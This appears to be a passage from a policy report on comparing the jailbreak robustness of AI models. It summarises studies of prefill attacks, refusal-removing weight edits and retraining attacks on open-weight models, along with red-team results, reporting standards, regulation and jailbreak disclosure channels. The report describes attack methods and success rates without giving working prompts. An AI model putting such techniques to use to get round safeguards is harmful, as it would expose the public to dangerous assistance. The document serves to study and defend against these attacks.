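### What happens when attackers get more control

The best evidence on access tiers comes from open-weight models, because researchers can run them with any kind of access. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 50 such models on 179 clearly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tried five different openings per request for each of 23 kinds of prefill. For a fair comparison, they sent each request without a prefill the same number of times.

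The table shows the success rate of the best kind of prefill, with five tries per request. The plain-request column gives the best result from groups of five tries. For three models, Struppek and colleagues also tested versions with weights edited to remove refusals.

| Model | Plain requests | Best prefill | Edited weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 7.8% | 91.6% | Not tested |
| GLM-4.7 | 15.6% | 73.7% | Not tested |
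| gpt-oss-120b | 0.6% | 90.5% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 5.6% | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 32.4% | 78.2% |

The robustness ranking of models can reverse when attackers get more access. Kimi K2 Thinking looked more robust than GLM-4.7 when attackers could only send prompts, but less robust when they could write the start of the reply (prefill). The ranking of gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Next Instruct also reversed, both with prefill and when attackers could edit the weights.

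The reversal between Kimi and GLM is less certain than it looks in the table. Struppek and colleagues counted an answer as harmful only if two automated judges agreed. According to one of those judges alone, Kimi gave harmful answers to 52.0% of plain requests and GLM to 24.6%, so GLM was already more robust without prefill. The order also didn't reverse on a second set of 313 requests about other harms, where GLM was slightly more robust on plain requests and much more robust with prefill.

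Both judges ranked gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Next Instruct in the same order on plain requests. The order reversed with edited weights, but an attacker would get nearly everything from either model. The 6.7-point difference is small and might come from how thoroughly someone had removed the refusals from each one.

*Sockpuppetting* (2026) found a similar pattern in three open models. The Qwen model was the least likely to comply with plain harmful requests but the most vulnerable to the attacks tested. Struppek and colleagues describe the three models as small or outdated, so this result adds only a little support.

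Further training seems to shrink the differences between models more than it changes their ranking. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine attacks, most of which retrained the model, on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. The team tried 40 settings for each combination of attack and model, then chose the one that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on a knowledge test by more than 10%. This limit matters because some heavily retrained models comply with everything but are no longer capable enough to be useful.

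Hossain and colleagues scored harmfulness from 0 to 1. Before any attack, Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 and its base version scored 0.31. After the worst attack, every model with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no special defense scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Early tests on two larger models gave similar results. A ranking of these models by how they respond to plain requests would therefore be almost useless to someone worried about attackers who retrain them.

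*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) found much larger differences between models after a different attack, which edits the weights to remove refusals. Some small models stopped refusing most harmful requests, while others, including a Qwen3 model, refused almost as often as before. The study used only 100 prompts per model, half of them harmful. Qwen3 models did badly in *TamperBench*, which used several attacks and searched for the best settings, so Qwen3's good result in the first study may show only that this particular edit failed.

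There seems to be no comparable study of closed models. Outsiders can't edit the weights of Claude or GPT-6, but they could test the same models through an app, an API and, where the developer offers one, a fine-tuning service. Until someone does, it is unknown whether the models' ranking reverses across access tiers. The results for open models are a reason not to assume that it stays the same.

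### Telling the causes apart

Two tests can produce different results because their attackers had different access, targeted different harms or put in different amounts of effort. The cause is easiest to identify when only one of these differs.

| Models or tests | Access | Harms | Attacker effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.7, without and with prefill | Different | Same | Similar |
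| Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, plain chemical and cyber requests | Same | Different | Same |
| gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Next Thinking, two ways of using prefill | Same | Same | Different |
| Cisco's single messages and conversations | Same | Probably different | Different |
| 0DIN and FAR.AI on GPT-5.6 | Not stated by 0DIN | Unclear | Different |

When FAR.AI sent plain requests to the APIs of Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, their ranking depended on the type of harm, which an overall score would hide. Grok's API blocked far more of the chemical requests than Sol's did, but Sol's blocked most of the cyber requests and Grok's blocked none.

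Attackers with the same prefill access can get very different results depending on their skill. When Struppek and colleagues placed general-purpose text at the start of the models' reasoning, the best version succeeded on 17.3% of requests for gpt-oss-120b and 32.4% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. When they used prefill to skip the reasoning altogether, the rate for gpt-oss-120b rose to 90.5%, but Qwen3-Next mostly still reasoned. With prefills tailored to each model, the rates reached 92.2% and 83.8%. gpt-oss-120b was therefore the more robust model against the first method, but the less robust one against an attacker who also knew the second.

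Sometimes the causes of conflicting results can't be separated. Anthropic found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5 against its automated attacker in cybersecurity. But *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that the attack success rate fell from 5.76% on Opus 4.8 to 2.72% on Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% on a later point release, presumably Fable 5.1. The success rate of an attack that uses a single persuasive message rose from 0.42% to 7.63%, almost as high as the rate for an attack that uses far more resources to search through many prompts.

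The study treats the higher rate for the persuasive message as a real loss of robustness, but attributes most of the change for the more expensive attack to the newer model refusing less often. The model's weakest areas in the study included child safety, which Anthropic's cyber test did not cover, and the study's attackers used different methods from Anthropic's. Either difference could explain why Anthropic found no loss. Running both kinds of attack on the same cyber tasks would show whether Fable 5.1 is more vulnerable to persuasion in general or only in other harm areas.

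## What to disclose so that models can be compared

Many conflicts between tests remain unresolved because the published descriptions leave out simple facts. 0DIN presumably knew which variant of GPT-5.6 it had attacked, and Gray Swan presumably knew whether any production classifiers were on during its 2025 challenge. Several groups have proposed standards for reporting such details.

### Standards for reporting a test

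In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out a checklist for reporting tests of dangerous abilities in chemistry and biology. They developed it with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It covers only reporting, so a developer could score well by thoroughly describing a poor test.

STREAM is for tests of what a model can do, but much of it also suits tests of how hard its safeguards are to break.

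| What STREAM asks developers to report | How it applies to a safeguard test |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | Should also cover the classifiers, system prompt and fallback model |
| Safeguards active during the test | Applies unchanged |
| Whether anyone compared the automated grader with people or other graders | Needs error rates for each model |
| Number of runs and the uncertainty | Should also cover the number of tries per goal |
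| Results under other conditions | Results with and without classifiers |
| Methods for getting the model's best performance | Becomes a description of the attack |
| Human performance on the same test | Mostly irrelevant; the same attack on another model is a better comparison |
| Results that would prove the conclusion wrong | A threshold set in advance, such as hours of expert attack |

Anthropic came close to meeting the last item when it predicted that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would withstand several days of attack by top experts. STREAM also covers notable disagreements about what the results mean, which would include cases where testers submit a jailbreak and the developer decides it doesn't count. The checklist has no items for the attacker's access, skill or hours, because a capability test has no attacker.

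GovAI, an AI governance research organization, has made seven recommendations specifically about safeguards. Its *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* groups them under four principles.

- Comparability (recommendations 1 and 2): Developers should use shared benchmarks, separate the results by type of biological risk, and report how many harmless requests they block. They should also report in a standard way how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs afterward.
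- Deployment (3): They should report on each major configuration of a model instead of once per model.
- Change over time (4 and 5): They should specify how safeguards will become stricter as the model gives more help with biology, and how they reassess safeguards after new findings.
- Legitimate science (6 and 7): They should give vetted researchers broader access, with extra oversight to make up for any safeguards they relax.

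The third recommendation would make a large difference because vetted defenders can get GPT-6 Astra to do far more exploit work than ordinary customers can. A single robustness figure for Astra would therefore be badly misleading.

GovAI also outlines how to combine results into overall "safeguard levels" for different kinds of attacker. These levels would cover access controls and monitoring after release, which current tests mostly ignore. A single level would be convenient for a regulator, but it could hide the kind of weakness SecureBio found behind GPT-6.2 Astra's classifiers.

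### Describing the testers' access and checking their claims

Charnock and colleagues divide a tester's access into three parts: what the tester can do with the model, what the developer tells the tester, and how much time the tester has. They then propose three levels of access.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send requests and read the outputs | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
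| AL2 | Grey-box: also see some internals, such as activations | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box: full access, including fine-tuning | Comprehensive | A step-change in ability, or a release that depends on the test |

The European Union's code of practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining the term. Charnock and colleagues think their access levels match the code's three standards of appropriateness: best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods.

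A label such as AL2 is quick to report but can hide important differences. For example, AISI's deep access to ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 doesn't fit neatly into one level. Charnock and colleagues count helpful-only models and disabled classifiers as black-box access, so AISI's access to the models may have fit AL1 while its information was closer to AL2. Reporting the three parts separately would be clearer. Readers also need to know what ordinary customers can do, because the levels describe the tester's access, not the attacker's.

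Developers have security reasons to limit this access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which Google supported, lists seven kinds of risk, including model theft, leaked login details and access that continues after the test should have ended. It matches six types of access to these risks and proposes controls such as time limits. It also calls for evaluators and developers to agree on shared access tiers, which would also make published tests easier to compare.

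Even a complete report is only as reliable as its author. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors check developers' safety claims against non-public evidence. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit provides. At AAL-1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more private information and also examine risks across the company. At AAL-4, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

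An auditor could have checked, for example, Anthropic's account of what CAISI's researchers thought of Fable 5's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and want it to be harder for companies to shop around for a favorable auditor. Some of the authors work for organizations that evaluate or audit AI systems, so they could benefit from the increased demand for audits. But many other industries use independent auditors for similar reasons.

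### What developers must report by law

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) includes a safety chapter for the few developers of the most advanced models. Companies that sign it commit to safeguards robust enough against jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks for the way they release the model. The more their decision to release the model depends on these safeguards, the more thoroughly they must test them under such attacks.

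California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is less specific. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how they use outsiders to assess their safeguards, but the law doesn't prescribe any particular test.

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
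|---|---|---|
| Detailed test results | Go to the EU's AI Office | No general duty to send them to the state |
| Public version | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce the risks | Summaries of risk assessments, their results and outsiders' involvement |
| Redactions | Allowed in the public summary | Allowed, but the developer must describe and justify them where it safely can, and keep the original for five years |
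| When a new report is due | After changes that undermine the case for release, and usually every six months for the most capable models | With each new or substantially modified model |

The report for the AI Office contains most of the information needed to compare models. According to the European Commission, it covers the versions on the market and how their safeguards differ, how the developer ran and scored each test, and what access and resources the testers had. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except those required by national security laws. The public summary only has to describe the results and safeguards at a high level.

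Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) also notes that California requires public disclosure, while under the EU rules the information goes to regulators. Neither guarantees that an outside researcher can find out how many hours someone spent attacking a model or how many tries they had.

SB 53 may also leave out many of the cybersecurity tests covered so far. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with biological or chemical weapons, but it includes cyberattacks only when a model carries them out without meaningful human oversight. A jailbreak that helps a human hacker seems to fall outside that definition. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that announces "no universal jailbreak" without defining the term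 might therefore not break any rule.

More disclosure may follow. By October 2026, New York and Illinois had passed their own laws on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that California's governor also signed bills on independent audits in September. He described them as the first American standards for such audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* (2026). Standards for auditors could make a developer's claims easier to trust, but they would not by themselves make two developers run comparable tests.

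### A short disclosure form

A developer or tester could report what a comparison needs in ten lines.

1. System version: the model, classifiers, system prompt and fallback model, with dates.
2. Access: the tiers tested, any tiers that customers have but nobody tested, and anything the testers could see that customers can't.
3. Harm areas, with a separate result for each.
4. Attacker effort: skill, hours and budget.
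5. Tries: how many goals, how many tries at each, and whether one success was enough.
6. Success criterion, including the threshold for a universal jailbreak.
7. Judge error: false positive and false negative rates on each model.
8. Testers: who ran the test, who paid and who could stop publication.
9. Harmless requests blocked by the same configuration.
10. Changes to the model or its safeguards since the test.

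The eighth line matters because outside testing can mean very different things. *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reports that xAI told the institute it had commissioned outside tests but did not name the evaluators. Google DeepMind's own experts rated the severity of what paid outside evaluators had found. SecureBio, by contrast, has published its own reports on models it tested before release.

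Two of the most prominent recent results are natural to compare. Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1, and four private firms found no jailbreak of GPT-6 Astra that met OpenAI's criteria.

| Line | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Fable 5.1 with its cyber safeguards | Astra with its safeguards |
| Access | Not stated | Special API that showed which stage blocked a request |
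| Harm areas | Cybersecurity | Apparently cybersecurity |
| Attacker effort | Red-teaming firm, about 74 hours; budget not stated | Red-teaming firms; hours and budget not stated |
| Tries | Over 6,500 requests; number of tasks attempted not stated | Not stated |
| Success criterion | Working exploits, excluding help that Anthropic's policy allows | More forbidden help from a model that keeps enough skill; thresholds not stated |
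| Judge error | Not stated | Not stated |
| Testers | Trajectory Labs, under contract to Anthropic; power to stop publication not stated | Four unnamed firms; power to stop publication not stated |
| Harmless requests blocked | More defensive coding than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5; no rate stated | 4.7% on SecureBio's biology benchmark; no rate stated for cybersecurity |
| Changes since | Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November | OpenAI added mitigations, then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November |

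It would be unfair to call either model more robust on this evidence. The number of hours for Fable 5.1 at least allows a rough bound. Suppose a team like Trajectory Labs has the same chance of finding a universal jailbreak in every hour, and the average search takes m hours. The chance of finding none in 74 hours is then

e^(−74/m).

This falls below 5% if m is less than about 25. The result is good evidence against an average search time much shorter than 25 hours, but it doesn't show that the average is as long as 74 hours. Real searches don't have a constant chance of success, so this is only a rough guide. OpenAI doesn't report the hours for Astra, so even this calculation is impossible there.

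The companies or their testers should already know nearly everything missing from the table. The main exception is judge error, which they could measure only if people labeled a sample of answers from each model. Filling in the form would show how the tests differ, but a fair ranking would still require running the same attacks on both models under similar conditions.

Government institutes are working on shared methods too. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, issued the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, which gives guidance for outside evaluators. The UK AISI expects the guidance to make evaluations more comparable. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators explain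 what context their results apply to, since a test that imitates typical users may reveal little about malicious ones.

### Objections to publishing more

Developers could object that disclosing details helps attackers. Working prompts and the exact rules a classifier follows clearly would help them, but the number of hours in a test or the error rate of a judge would be almost no help to them. Lines 2 and 3 are harder to decide, because a list of untested access tiers or weak harm areas could show attackers where to start.

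A developer could delay publishing those lines until it has fixed the weaknesses. Alternatively, McCaslin and colleagues suggest leaving sensitive details out of the public report, giving them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publishing a statement from that body. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose redacted public reports, with full versions for company boards and sometimes regulators. The public would still have to trust the people who read the full version, but that seems better than trusting only the developer, especially if the statement confirms that the redactions hide no failed test.

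Test results go out of date quickly, as Anthropic's changes to Fable 5's classifiers show. A full expert test after every such change would be too slow and expensive. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings list the assumptions they depend on and expire automatically when one no longer holds. Developers could also rerun a fixed set of old attacks after each update, which costs little, and save long expert tests for major changes. This would catch some weaknesses that an update had reintroduced, but not new ones.

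Under the EU code, a developer that deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines the case for releasing it must finish a new assessment before customers get the change. Making a biology classifier much less strict could count as such a change. The AI Office would learn of it, but people who had read an old robustness score might not, so the form has a line for later changes.

Robustness scores also leave out how often a classifier blocks harmless requests. Suppose 100 out of a million requests are harmful. A classifier that blocks 99% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones stops 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones. Another classifier might also block 99% of harmful requests but only 0.1% of harmless ones, or about 1,000. The two would get the same score on a test that used only harmful requests, even though the first blocks ten times as many harmless ones.

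The form therefore includes the share of harmless requests blocked, as GovAI recommends. On the benchmark in SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, GPT-6 Astra refused more hazardous requests than GPT-5.6 Sol but answered fewer harmless ones. A single score isn't enough to judge whether that is a good trade, because the answer depends on how dangerous the additional refused requests were and how much the unanswered harmless ones mattered to the people who sent them.

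The most difficult objection to a shared test is that developers may train for it, which is already a risk with Gray Swan's benchmarks and FAR.AI's Minimal Standard. Stopping developers from fixing the flaws that testers find would be wasteful, but testers could report separate results for public attacks and for attacks they have held back. A large gap between the two would suggest that the developer had prepared for the test.

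Held-back attacks lose their value once the developer sees them, and developers can usually record what people send to their models. The EU code addresses part of this problem by having signatories agree not to train on evaluators' test runs without permission, both in outside evaluations before release and in later access for independent researchers. Outsiders would find it hard to check whether a company had kept this promise, so testers would still need to replace some attacks regularly.

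### How outsiders report jailbreaks

Planned tests don't find every jailbreak, and someone who discovers one later may have no good way to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reviewed the reporting channels in August 2026.

| Developer | Available channel | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cybersecurity | Open program for Fable 5 with no confidentiality agreement | No payment |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, weapons of mass destruction | Paid bounty programs | Researchers must be accepted, sign a confidentiality agreement and submit to unpublished grading criteria |
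| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form | No suitable place to describe the method |
| SpaceXAI | Email address | No guarantee of a reply |
| Meta | Security program excludes jailbreaks | No dedicated channel |

Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak in October 2025. He included evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. Google says fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, so a disclosure program isn't the right solution. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some defenses can learn from a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

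Confidentiality agreements also distort comparisons between models. If one developer lets researchers publish jailbreaks after a fix and another never does, the first may look less robust because more of its failures are public. It is unclear whether someone who has signed an agreement with one developer may warn another developer that the same jailbreak works on its model, though Anthropic's cyber program explicitly allows this.

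Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes soon.

- Confidentiality agreements should cover harmful answers and full prompts, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. Researchers should also be free to inform governments and other affected developers.
- Developers should publish their criteria for serious jailbreaks.
- Reporting programs should run all year and cover many kinds of harm.
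- Developers should regularly share jailbreaks and defenses with each other. The Frontier Model Forum already has an agreement for this, but its members could publish how much they use it.

For the longer term, the two authors propose an independent clearinghouse. It would accept jailbreak reports from anyone it had vetted, grade them consistently and notify every affected developer at once. Researchers would keep the details private for a limited time while the developers worked on a fix. The clearinghouse would then publish the number of jailbreaks for each model, how severe they were and how long the fixes took.

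Counts of reported jailbreaks would be hard to compare, because popular models attract more attackers and larger rewards attract more reports. The time to fix a jailbreak would be more informative, particularly when the same method worked on several models and their developers learned of it on the same day. But a developer could quickly block one version of an attack without fixing the underlying weakness, so someone would have to test variations of the attack.

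Software security has had a similar arrangement since 1988, when the CERT Coordination Center began handling reports of flaws that affect several companies. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI systems into the same process. Taking part is still voluntary, and developers may hesitate partly because a written record of a known jailbreak could help someone sue them for negligence if they fail to fix it.
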